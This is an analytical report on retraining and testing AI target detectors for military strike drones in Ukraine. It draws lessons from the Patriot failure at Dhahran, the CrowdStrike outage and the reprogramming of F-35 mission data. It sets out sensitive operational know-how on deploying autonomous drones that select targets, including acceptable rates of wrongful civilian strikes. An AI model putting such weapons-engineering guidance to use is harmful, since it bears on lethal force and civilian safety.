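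Language models also regress, failing after an update at tasks they could do before. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of five models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those, at least 8 percent in every case. They also looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would predict these failures. Several signs helped on some tasks, but none worked for all. Engineers who update a detector should probably not count on finding a sign that works for every task.

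An enemy can exploit these losses by returning to an old disguise. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes the same danger in software that detects malicious phone apps, where attackers can reuse old malware that an updated detector has begun to miss. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that even when an update makes an image classifier more robust on average, attacks can fool the new model in individual cases where the old one resisted them. Engineers therefore have to test even a robust detector against attacks again after every update.

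### When every drone has the same fault

Drones running the same model tend to make the same mistakes, unlike human pilots watching the same road. Suppose a drone misses a passing truck 30 percent of the time. If each drone's misses were independent, five drones in a row would all miss the same truck only about once in 400 times. But if the misses come from a flaw in the shared model, the four extra drones improve the odds of spotting the truck very little. A flaw shared by a whole fleet can therefore do more harm than its average error rate suggests, especially once the enemy learns which trucks the drones miss.

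The variety of Ukrainian drones makes updating them laborious, but it also gives some protection against flawed updates, because one company's bad model doesn't affect another's drones. A fault in a widely used module would still reach drones from dozens of makers.

No public account seems to describe a retrained detector that failed at the front in this war, on either side. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because neither army has any reason to publish them and units may not recognise them. Schwennesen and colleagues saw operators coping with every degree of poor performance, often without knowing the cause. If a drone flies past a truck, the crew may blame jamming, bad light or the pilot before they suspect last week's update. Schwennesen and colleagues also found that reviews after missions don't keep up with units' changes to their equipment.

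Investigators have traced failures in two other systems from the original fault to its consequences. Corrected software reached one system too late, and the other received a faulty update too quickly.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, explains that the battery's computer became less accurate the longer it ran, and had been running for more than 100 hours.

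The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary cannot represent 0.1 exactly, just as decimal cannot represent one third, so the stored value was too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, the computed time was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place.

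That error alone should have been harmless. The computer tracked a missile by the time between two radar pulses, and subtracting one time from the other cancels an error that is nearly the same in both. According to the computer scientist Robert Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the error remained because a software update was incomplete. The Army had modified the software several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one change introduced a more accurate way to convert the time. The program needed this conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert the new version in all of them. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole error in the result.

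The Army learned of the problem on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, when it received Israeli data showing that the area where the radar looked had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of running. Engineers released corrected software on 16 February, but it didn't reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the Scud hit. Army officials told GAO that arranging air and ground transport in wartime had caused the delay.

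Of the 15 days between the Israeli data and the arrival of the new software, the correction took 5 and delivery took 10. Saving two days at any step might have been enough, but delivery had by far the most time to cut, so sending the software over a data link would have helped more than skipping tests.

A clear instruction could have reached Patriot crews sooner than any software update. Turning the system off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so a restart every few hours would have kept the timing error small. The Israeli figures implied that a battery would lose track of Scuds after about 20 hours, but Army officials didn't do that calculation and assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for that long. On 21 February they sent a message warning of "very long run times" without saying how long that was. When a detector fails, the quickest remedy may be to tell crews which roads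 or paint patterns it can't handle, because that doesn't require retraining the detector.

The Patriot failure at Dhahran supports faster delivery of updates, and it is usually described as a case of an update that came too late. But on Skeel's account, an earlier rushed update had made a harmless inaccuracy dangerous. A test run of a day or two would probably have exposed the error, and the Army ran an endurance test afterwards. US commanders had also chosen not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared causing a shutdown, so the crucial data had to come from Israel.

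The corrected software might not have saved the 28 soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches customers' computers for signs of an attack. Like an army that faces new camouflage, the company has to respond quickly when attackers change their methods. New versions of its program went through extensive testing and a staged release, first inside the company and then to early adopters. Small files with new detection rules skipped the staged release so they could reach customers faster.

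On 19 July 2024 one of the small files crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that by then the file had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into endless restarts. Withdrawing the file did not repair those machines. About 99 percent of the company's Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

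CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to one kind of rule, whose definition listed 21 values to compare when the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every test and every earlier file had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The file of 19 July had a specific value to match there instead, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist. A separate checking tool had approved the file because it was written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

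CrowdStrike had trusted the file partly because four earlier ones of the same kind had worked. But all four had the same wildcard, so their success was no evidence that the part that failed would work. Trying the file on a few hundred computers first would probably have revealed the crash within minutes, since it happened the next time Windows sent the program a certain routine message. The update was hardly urgent, because it was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and delaying it a day would have done customers very little harm.

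The company sent out its own AI models with the fully tested versions of the program, not through the fast channel. Afterwards it began releasing the small files in stages too. Each new file now goes to a test group and then to successively wider groups, and the company waits after each step to watch for crashes or a surge in false alarms.

A drone module that crashes is easier to deal with than a detector that runs smoothly but misses trucks. The crew will usually notice the crash before take-off, whereas the faulty detector would pass the checks that CrowdStrike lacked.

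### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a detector makes an error with probability *p* each time, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a long clean run is unlikely. The largest *p* that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ *n*), or about 3 ÷ *n*.

To claim with 95 percent confidence that a detector makes errors less than 1 percent of the time, engineers need 300 trials without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 475 trials to make the same claim, and if two occur, they need about 630.

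Small tests therefore prove very little. A model that finds all twelve striped trucks in the earlier example may still miss up to 22 percent of such trucks. Even if the four successful deployments that CrowdStrike relied on had been independent, the failure rate could still have been 53 percent.

Each trial also has to use a different truck, because 300 frames of one truck on one road are closer to a single trial than to 300. The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. The Army could not have learned from a thousand short runs of a Patriot how it would perform after 100 hours of continuous operation. A detector that passes on 300 striped trucks in June sunshine may do worse in fog, and the enemy can look for conditions that the engineers didn't test.

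Showing that an update is no more dangerous to civilians is in one respect easier than showing that it works, because the archive already has plenty of footage of civilian vehicles, while footage of trucks in the new paint is scarce at first. Civilian owners also don't repaint their vehicles to fool drones. If the new model flags none of 3,000 different civilian trucks and buses, its false alarm rate for them is probably below 0.1 percent. On the road with 200 civilian trucks a day, that would mean at most one false alarm every five days. If the test included only 300 vehicles and the model flagged none, the limit would be two false alarms a day. Engineers can collect and label the test footage before any new disguise appears, and should include brightly painted vans and buses.

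A small test is more informative if the old and new models are run on the same pictures, because only the pictures on which they disagree matter. Suppose engineers try both on 200 trucks in the old green paint. The new model misses 12 that the old one found, and finds 3 that the old one missed. If the two models were equally good, a result this bad or worse for the new one would occur less than 2 percent of the time. So 200 trucks are enough to reveal a fairly modest loss, but measuring it precisely would take far more.

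### Tests that fit into hours or days

The times below assume a module that processes 30 pictures a second, 100 clear truck sightings a day in reconnaissance video, and 20 flights a day with the new model. A unit with different numbers can scale the times accordingly.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression suite of 50,000 labelled pictures | Forgotten targets and false alarms on known civilian vehicles | Anything absent from the collection | Half an hour |
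| Full-length run on the drone's module | Crashes, overheating and errors that grow with time | Most recognition errors | Under 2 hours |
| Simulation with 36,000 computer-made pictures | Weakness at particular angles, distances or light levels | Details that the simulation gets wrong | 10 hours at one picture a second |
| New model running silently beside the old one | Differences on current roads and in current weather | Trucks that both models miss | 3 days for 300 sightings |
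| Staged release | Large drops in successful strikes | Rare errors, including most wrongful strikes | Half a day to 2.5 days |

A regression suite is a collection of cases that every new version has to pass. It differs from the validation set described earlier mainly in its purpose, which is to compare the new version with the last one, case by case. Engineers add to it whenever something goes wrong in the field. For a truck detector, it should contain every target type, every earlier disguise and many civilian vehicles. A single overall score is not enough, because a gain on green trucks could hide a complete failure to detect a rarer target, such as a rocket launcher.

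As with the validation set, engineers should run the suite on the drone's own module. They can catch other kinds of faults by running the module for the length of a full flight. A Hornet flies for less than two hours, so two hours of recorded video played into the module is enough. For the Patriot, the equivalent test would have taken several days. Both tests can run while people sleep, and engineers can split them across several modules.

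In a simulator, engineers can place a striped truck at any distance and turn it through a full circle, which no unit could do at the front. These tests are most useful for finding weak spots. If the new model stops detecting the truck when the truck faces the camera, the engineers know which real footage to look for. The simulated detection rate is less trustworthy, as with synthetic training pictures.

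In silent running, the new model processes live video but does not affect any decision. Operators see only the old model's output, and reviewers later look at the moments when the two disagreed. Ukraine's central video system suits this because its servers can run two models at once and the reconnaissance drones usually return. However, reconnaissance footage comes from better cameras and different heights than strike drone footage, so some faults will show up only in the last step.

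In a staged release, a unit might load the new model onto 50 of its 1,000 drones and compare their results with those of the others. If 70 percent of flights normally end in a hit and the new model cuts that to 10 percent, the unit will almost always notice within ten flights. If the rate falls only to 50 percent, the unit needs about 50 flights for a 90 percent chance of noticing. The two groups should fly over the same roads on the same days, or a change in Russian jamming could look like a fault in the model. The unit should also choose the drones at random, because giving the new model to the best crew would make it look better than it is.

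Staged release protects civilians much less. If the new model causes one wrongful strike in every 1,000 flights, there is a 95 percent chance that the first 50 flights will include none. The test on 3,000 civilian vehicles has to come before the first flight, because real flights can reveal this kind of error only after a wrongful strike has happened.

If the results are bad, the unit can go back to the old model, immediately on drones that still hold it and in about five minutes per drone by cable on the rest. That also restores the old blind spot. For language models, Sheng and Lu suggest a partial rollback, in which the new version is used in general and only the riskiest cases go to the old one. An army could similarly keep both detectors on the drone and let the crew choose before launch. They might pick the new model for a road where striped trucks have appeared and the old one elsewhere.

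Some of this testing need not delay the update. The first two tests take a morning, and the simulation can run overnight. During a staged release, the first drones are already hunting with the new model, and silent running can continue after the release has begun. Under the assumptions of the earlier trade-off formula, one extra day of testing was worthwhile even if only missed trucks counted, so tests that take hours are easily worth the delay.

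### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

A commander who approved a drone based on last month's tests has little evidence about this month's model. This is a legal problem as well as a practical one, because the law of armed conflict requires forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. All three depend on knowing roughly how a weapon will behave.

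Schwennesen and colleagues report that systems in Ukraine often go into use before formal reviews are complete. Volunteers, private firms and combat units may all have worked on the same drone. If it hits the wrong target, responsibility could lie with the designer, the person who modified it, the operator or the commander, and it may be impossible to tell which.

They don't conclude that Ukraine is breaking the law. The law requires what is feasible in the circumstances, and a country fighting for its existence cannot run the trials a peacetime army would. But it must still do the testing that is feasible. The circumstances might excuse skipping a month of field trials, but it is hard to see how they would excuse skipping a regression suite that takes half an hour and uses pictures that already exist.

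In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) writes that American frameworks for military AI call for extensive testing, human control and formal certification. He puts the usual time from concept to deployment at five to ten years. To shorten it, he proposes testing prototypes in combat with allies such as Ukraine, under ethical review boards that decide within 72 hours instead of six months.

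A 72-hour board review is fast for a new weapon but slow for a routine update. If the paint changes every 14 days, the review would take up a fifth of each cycle, and it would last longer than the 24 to 48 hours that West and colleagues allow for the entire update. It would be more practical for a board to review the update procedure once and set limits. Engineers could then retrain the detector on new disguises of approved targets without further review, as long as the model passed the agreed tests. They would still have to go back to the board to add a new type of target or to let the drone attack without confirmation.

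Lowering the confidence threshold should count as an update too, even though it doesn't change the model's parameters and may not look like a new version.

Schwennesen and colleagues want legal and technical review near the units, with short checks each time someone modifies a system. They consider approval before deployment necessary but insufficient. They also want armies to test whether operators can stop an attack in time, instead of assuming they can. At a higher level, someone has to decide whether one unit's improvised fix should spread to others or be withdrawn. They found that this oversight is falling behind the pace of change at the front.

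### The cost of waiting

Every day that a working update spends in testing, trucks get through with shells that will kill Ukrainian soldiers. People who object to hurried updates have to count those deaths too, even though, unlike at Dhahran, nobody can name the victims.

Ruzic argues that an army that eliminates risk before fielding a weapon merely moves the risk to the battlefield, where its soldiers meet an enemy who has already adapted. His main example is the Lancet, a Russian attack drone whose makers respond to operators' complaints within weeks and send out upgrades without formal certification. He notes that in Ukraine, developers work close to the units and push out software updates under fire.

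The example shows that Russia could update the Lancet quickly, but not how many of its updates were bad. Ruzic accepts that reliability suffers under this approach and that Russian secrecy hides the failure rates. The 77.7 percent hit rate he quotes is a Russian claim. He is also comparing weeks with years, so an army could accept his argument about ten-year programmes and still take a day to check a new detector.

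Where to use the update first matters at least as much as how long to test it. After the morning's tests, the new model could go straight to the servers that analyse reconnaissance video, where a false alarm wastes a few seconds of a reviewer's time. Ukraine would then begin finding striped trucks again on the first day. Drones whose operators confirm each target would get the update next, provided the operators have enough time to look. Drones that choose targets after losing their link would wait longest, because nobody can call them back. They would keep the old model until the civilian-vehicle tests and the staged release were complete.

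## Whether the method works outside Ukraine

A Ukrainian unit can try a new detector on fifty drones this week because Russian trucks will be on the road again tomorrow. Most armies have no enemy to test against, and in their next war they may have too little time, too few pictures or too few weapons to work this way.

Ruzic describes four features that let Ukraine adapt fast. Civilians raise money for a particular need within days, Brave1 moves commercial technology to the front within weeks, developers work close to the units, and volunteers, small firms and soldiers act as one system. He calls these features "not transferable as a peacetime model", because people accept loose rules and personal risk only while their country's existence is at stake. But he thinks other armies can copy parts of the system, such as placing engineers with units and paying contractors for results in combat.

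West and colleagues give an example of engineers and units working together. In mid-2022, they write, new Russian camouflage and decoys confused the recognition software on Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. Soldiers sent fresh pictures to volunteer programmers, who retrained the model, and within days a patch restored the drones' ability to find Russian positions. If accurate, the example shows a full update cycle countering visual deception. But they name no unit or model and give no detection rates, and mid-2022 is early for such software on small drones. Another army would need better evidence before basing a plan on this case.

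The table sets the conditions that matter most for retraining a detector against three other kinds of war.

| What Ukraine has | Short war | War at sea over long distances | Expensive missiles in small numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of continuous contact | One update cycle, or none | Sightings may be days apart | Few firings to learn from |
| Engineers close to units | Only if they are there on the first day | Most would work at a distant base | Mostly at the manufacturer |
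| Cheap drones to lose in trials | Only those bought beforehand | Longer range makes each drone dearer | No |
| Abundant footage | Very little of any new disguise | Little, from a few aircraft and satellites | Little from the missiles, more from other sensors |
| Working data links | Under attack from the start | Long, and risky to use | Needed only before launch |

### Short wars

The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 lasted 12 days. In a war that short, an enemy could reveal a new disguise on the first day and keep using it to the end. With a 10-day lag and the detection rates from the worked comparison, an ordinary detector would then find 43 percent of the trucks on average, and a robust detector that nobody updates would find 65 percent. The ordinary detector would do better overall only if the war lasted more than 25 days.

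In the From the Crow's Nest interview, Bryan Clark says he expects long wars because digital technology has spread so widely that neither side can easily overpower the other. He argues that a war over Taiwan could also turn into a slog. If he is right, there will be time for many updates, but an army has to survive the opening days to benefit from them, and planners can't know at the start how long a war will last.

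### War at sea

Ukraine's naval drones show that a force can adapt quickly at sea, but the Black Sea is small and Ukraine's engineers work on its shore. Odesa is about 300 kilometres from Sevastopol, whereas Guam is more than 2,500 kilometres from Taiwan.

Clark's other example is the American defence of shipping against the Houthis in Yemen. US forces first shot down drones and missiles with expensive interceptors, then learned to use jamming, guns and cheaper weapons. They adapted at sea, far from home, but the changes were to tactics and existing weapons. The Houthis also attacked repeatedly over many months, which gave the crews plenty of chances to learn.

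Visual detectors have some advantages at sea. A navy has far fewer ships than an army has trucks, and peacetime photographs show most large warships from many angles. Repainting a destroyer also takes much longer than repainting a truck, so its disguise can change less often. Canvas screens and decoys are quicker to set up, though, and a detector that accepts looser matches for warships may start flagging merchant ships.

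Distance mainly slows data transfer. Sending one terabyte at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. But if engineers need only 300 selected pictures of a megabyte each, they could receive them in 40 minutes at 1 megabit a second and send back a 10-megabyte model in under two minutes. Choosing those pictures on board is difficult when the detector hasn't recognised the ships in them. A ship or aircraft that transmits may also give away its position.

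### Expensive missiles

A staged release uses up weapons. In the earlier example, a unit needed about 50 flights to notice that a new model had cut the success rate from 70 percent to 50 percent. Fifty Hornets cost about $300,000, but 50 missiles at $1 million each would cost $50 million, and a country that owned 200 of them would use up a quarter of its stock.

Ruzic argues more broadly that Western forces buy superb equipment in quantities too small to absorb losses. His example is the Reaper drone, which costs more than $30 million. He also says that Patriot interceptions of Russian Kinzhal missiles have given NATO engineers useful data, so makers can learn from even a scarce weapon when it is used in combat.

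Updates are easy to distribute when there are few missiles. A workshop can update 200 by cable in a couple of days if it can reach them in their containers. Engineers can also test a missile's sensor many times for the price of the fuel by flying it past targets under an aircraft instead of launching the missile. The budget for an expensive missile can cover a better computer and a second sensor. These conditions favour a robust detector with rare, well-tested updates.

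### How aircraft learn about a new radar

Air forces have long done something similar to updating a detector. A military aircraft carries a receiver that picks up the pulses of enemy radars, measures properties such as their frequency, length and spacing, and compares the measurements with a library of known radars. The library and the instructions for responding to each threat make up a mission data file. If the enemy changes a radar's pulses, the receiver may mistake that radar for another or fail to identify it.

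Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes the American process for keeping these files current. Specialists detect the new signal, work out what it means for the aircraft, change the file and send it to the units. For the F-35 fighter, the data usually goes to engineers at centres in the United States after the aircraft lands, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. The engineers look for changes and decide whether they matter enough for an update. If so, they rework the file, a laboratory tests it with equipment that imitates radar signals, and the squadron loads it before the next flight.

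The published times mix goals with results, and few of them cover the whole process.

| What the time covers | Time | Goal or result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a new signal in the Cold War | Weeks to months | Result | Breaking Defense, 2025 |
| Routine updates for F-15s and B-52s | Every three months | Result | Breaking Defense, 2023 |
| First fully verified F-35 data for a new software version | 12–15 months | Forecast in 2017 | DOT&E |
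| An updated file for fighters in an exercise | Before the next mission | Result | Breaking Defense, 2023 |
| Understanding the system on Ukraine's F-16s | 2 weeks | Result | 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing |
| Answering the most dangerous new threats | 3 hours | Goal | Breaking Defense, 2023 |
| Answering the most advanced threats | Seconds to minutes | Goal | Vedula and colleagues |

The three-hour goal comes from Colonel Joshua Koslov, who called it a "moonshot" when he commanded the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing (Breaking Defense, *180 minutes to kill*, 2023). Two years later, his successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, said the wing had halved the time for some related work on jamming signals (Breaking Defense, *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development*, 2025). Neither officer gave a current figure for the full cycle. Vedula, Tingstad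 and colleagues want aircraft to reprogram themselves in flight, because even three hours is too slow against a radar that changes during the mission (*Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, 2023).

The F-35 shows signs of progress. *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (Smith, 2024) reports that a Navy team finished a mission data file early for a Marine squadron at sea. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that the work took half the usual production time and saved "days". If both figures describe the same step, a file normally takes days or a few weeks to produce, compared with the year or more that DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, expected for the first complete set in 2017.

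### Where reprogramming gets stuck

The first difficulty is collecting enough data. Breaking Defense reports that one aircraft may not record enough of an unfamiliar signal for anyone to analyse it, so Koslov wanted to pool recordings from sensors all over the world. The recordings run to terabytes, and in 2023 he said there was no way to move them from the front fast enough. At the end of 2024, Fenner was still looking for software that could pick out the unusual signals once the recordings arrived.

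Experts are scarce too. DefenseScoop's *Air Force spectrum wing activates new unit focused on reprogramming mission data* quotes Koslov as saying the wing serves more than 70 types of platform and 27 countries, including every F-35 in the world. He expects F-35s to spread out over the Pacific in a war with China, but does not want to put his programmers "out on rocks" with them. RUSI's *Airborne Electronic Warfare in NATO* describes the same skills as vital and scarce in Britain, one of the stronger European countries in this field.

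Testing has also lagged. In 2017, DOT&E found cumbersome software and outdated or incomplete hardware in the F-35 laboratory. In 2020, it reported that the laboratory still lacked the equipment to test the files fully under realistic stress. Some threats may also require a change to the aircraft's main software rather than just a new file. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report* says that those updates were taking 18 months instead of the planned 12.

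The most instructive failure was at a Red Flag exercise, where a unit flew without an updated file because nobody in the unit knew it had arrived. Older fighters had met a simulated threat that was missing from their files, and the umpires counted several as shot down. The unit's intelligence staff sent data to the wing in Florida, which returned a new file before the next mission. The pilots flew that mission without it and lost again, then loaded it the following day and survived.

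C4ISRNET's *Spectrum warfare wing's Koslov eyes fast retooling for wicked threats* (2023) quotes Koslov asking for a way to track which units have the new data and for backup ways to send it when the enemy is jamming the usual channel. Someone also has to check that the aircraft's equipment works, and Koslov complained that his inspectors could not do this on the F-35.

### A radar entry and a retrained detector

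West and colleagues take electronic warfare as proof that armies can update recognition models in the field. Electronic warfare is a good precedent for how to organise the work, because it has standing teams, a known route for data and people whose full-time job is to produce the next update.

The technical work differs, however. An engineer who has measured a new radar can add its frequency and pulse spacing to the library without changing the other entries. The new entry may overlap with an old one, so that the receiver confuses the two radars, but the engineer can check for overlaps before testing. A detector has no separate entry for a striped truck, so retraining it can also change how it classifies other objects, and engineers have to repeat the tests on rocket launchers and school buses.

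A new radar is also easier to notice than new paint, because it has to transmit to be useful and a receiver can record pulses it doesn't recognise. Updating in flight would be easier for radar too, because an aircraft can measure an unfamiliar radar by itself, whereas a drone that doesn't recognise a truck has no way to find out in flight what the object was.

A detector team probably can't update its software much faster than electronic warfare units update theirs. A well-funded electronic warfare wing with decades of experience aims for three hours and usually needs far longer, so an army starting from nothing should not plan on 24 hours.

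Aronson describes an American risk matrix that lets commanders in wartime accept a file after a shorter review, knowing the risk. This practice would also work well for new detectors. A commander could receive one with a note that engineers had tested it on civilian buses but not in fog.

### Learning from an enemy in peacetime

Clark and colleagues think an army can start learning before a war. They want the United States to build the means of adapting now and use it in encounters short of war. Clark points to China's aggressive patrols around its neighbours, from which China learns how others react and others learn how Chinese forces operate. He wants American forces to seek such encounters and record what they learn.

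This should work fairly well for radars and radios, because both sides use them every day. It works less well for disguises. Reconnaissance aircraft can photograph Chinese vehicles and ships in exercises, but China chooses what to show and can hold back its best camouflage paint until a war. Koslov expects the same problem with radars, since adversaries will probably switch on modes they have hidden in peacetime.

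Clark also wants to use these encounters for feints, showing an opponent things that American forces would not do in combat. China can do the same, for example by exercising for years with one camouflage pattern and going to war with another. Engineers who had trained a detector on the first pattern would have gained little.

In peacetime, an army is better placed to practise updating its detector than to predict how an enemy will disguise its vehicles. One team could paint vehicles in a secret pattern and drive them past the army's drones, while another team has to notice the disguise, collect pictures, retrain the detector and load it back onto the drones. The exercise would measure how long the whole update takes, which Ukraine has not published, and would show whether any units fail to load the new file.

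West and colleagues make a similar case for Australia. They warn that an army that allows autonomous systems to be changed in the field only during a major war will enter that war without knowing how to make the changes safely. Australia has no unit responsible for such changes and no uniformed specialists to staff one. The data is often inaccessible, the rules provide no quick way to approve a change, and doctrine doesn't cover changes in the field. They propose a support unit modelled on the one that produces mission data for Australian aircraft. The new unit would create, check and deliver an update within 24 to 72 hours, under limits that commanders had approved beforehand.

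Ruzic argues that Ukraine is the last chance to test reforms in combat before a war between major powers. He warns that countries that wait for that war will have to field unvalidated systems or let the enemy set the pace. His claim that this is the last chance is a guess, but countries that wait would still face the choice he describes. A trial against Russian disguises on Ukrainian roads may also be of little use for predicting how a weapon would perform in a strait full of merchant ships.

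Some of the obstacles Clark and colleagues describe are administrative. They write that in the United States, classification reviews add weeks, moving money adds months, and approving a programme adds years. A three-week classification review would exceed the 16.8-day break-even lag in the worked comparison, even without counting the time needed to label images.

Clark has an interest in the result, because he is advising the Pentagon on these investments. Much of the spending would still be sensible if the next war were too short for updates, because a labelled archive, simulators and test equipment also help engineers build a more robust detector before the war begins.

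### Learning from allies

Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, puts more weight on sharing lessons. In *Adaptation War*, a report for the American policy group SCSP, he argues that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now share what they learn from current wars. He proposes an Indo-Pacific centre like NATO's lessons-learned centre, with a way of adapting lessons from Ukraine to other theatres. In a shorter paper, also titled *Adaptation War*, he describes the danger as "One Learns, All Can Learn", meaning that Beijing may soon learn of a weakness that Russia finds in an American system.

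Detectors trained in Ukraine would need extensive adaptation for use elsewhere, because footage of Russian lorries in Ukrainian mud will not teach a model to recognise Chinese landing craft. Allies can more usefully share the labelling standard, the test procedure and the record of which kinds of disguise defeated which kinds of model. If Chinese engineers learn from Russia that stripes work against a certain type of detector, allies should at least have the same information.

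Electronic warfare again offers a precedent. British and Australian squadrons work on F-35 files alongside the Americans in Florida. When Ukraine received F-16s, an American team needed mission data for equipment it did not know. According to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *Dominate the spectrum*, the team used Danish and Norwegian data to understand the system in two weeks, then finished and tested the file in a partner's laboratory. The wing is praising its own people, and the two weeks do not include finishing and testing the file. But the team would presumably have taken much longer without the allies' data.

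Ryan also acknowledges that learning depends on people and that institutions with different cultures learn unevenly. A lessons centre can send out a warning about striped trucks within an hour, but an ally may have nobody able to retrain a model.

### The case against constant change

An army that keeps changing its equipment has trouble mass-producing it, training people to use it and maintaining it. Ken Miller, the host of From the Crow's Nest, is broadly sympathetic to Clark's ideas but put this objection to him more clearly than most critics have. Miller said that when a war exposes a problem, the military rushes a solution into the field, often in larger numbers than it needs and with no plan for sustaining it. Afterwards, he said, nobody knows how to use or maintain equipment acquired outside the normal process. He also worried that training, already uneven between the services, would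 become more fragmented.

The objection has merit for manufacturing. A manufacturer that changes a drone's airframe every month has to keep changing its tools and orders, and each version leaves behind its own spare parts. A somewhat worse drone whose design stays the same for a year may be available in far greater numbers.

Clark conceded that this was a good point and proposed dividing the force. Most of it would keep common equipment, training and supply, while a smaller part in each region would change often. Contractors would perhaps own and operate some of the regional systems. Operators would learn the basics in the common force and then serve a tour in the region. This seems workable, but it relies on contractors to run weapons that change often, close to a war, and each region would have its own detectors to test.

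Updating a detector avoids the most serious part of Miller's objection, because the new file runs on the same hardware and the factory can keep building the same drone. West and colleagues would also standardise the computers across different machines, so that engineers could prepare one model for many of them. Training is harder to protect from frequent changes, because operators have to learn what each new version tends to miss, and an update every two weeks gives them little time to gain that experience.

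### When both sides keep up

According to JED (2026), an electronic-warfare magazine, Clark says Ukraine held off a much larger army because of one factor, the speed of its adaptation. That leaves out a lot, including Western weapons and Russian mistakes. His account of the stalemate is more persuasive. Because both sides now keep up with each other, he sees no military resolution in sight and concludes that wars of this kind may have to end through diplomacy or economic pressure.

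Faster updates do little to improve a detector's average performance if the enemy speeds up by the same factor. Suppose Ukraine needs 10 days to update its detector after Russian crews repaint their trucks, and the crews then need 10 days to notice the update and repaint again. The detector is out of date half the time and finds 60 percent of the trucks on average. If both sides cut their times to 5 days, neither figure changes.

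| Ukraine's time to update | Russia's time to repaint | Ordinary detector | Robust detector, also updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 days | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 5 days | 5 days | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 10 days | 5 days | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 5 days | 10 days | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Neither side can safely slow its updates alone, because it would then find or hide fewer trucks. If both sides double their speed, neither finds or hides more trucks, and engineers have half as long to check that a new model does not mistake buses for trucks. When both sides update at the same speed, the ordinary detector also does worse than a robust one, which achieves 65 percent without any updates.
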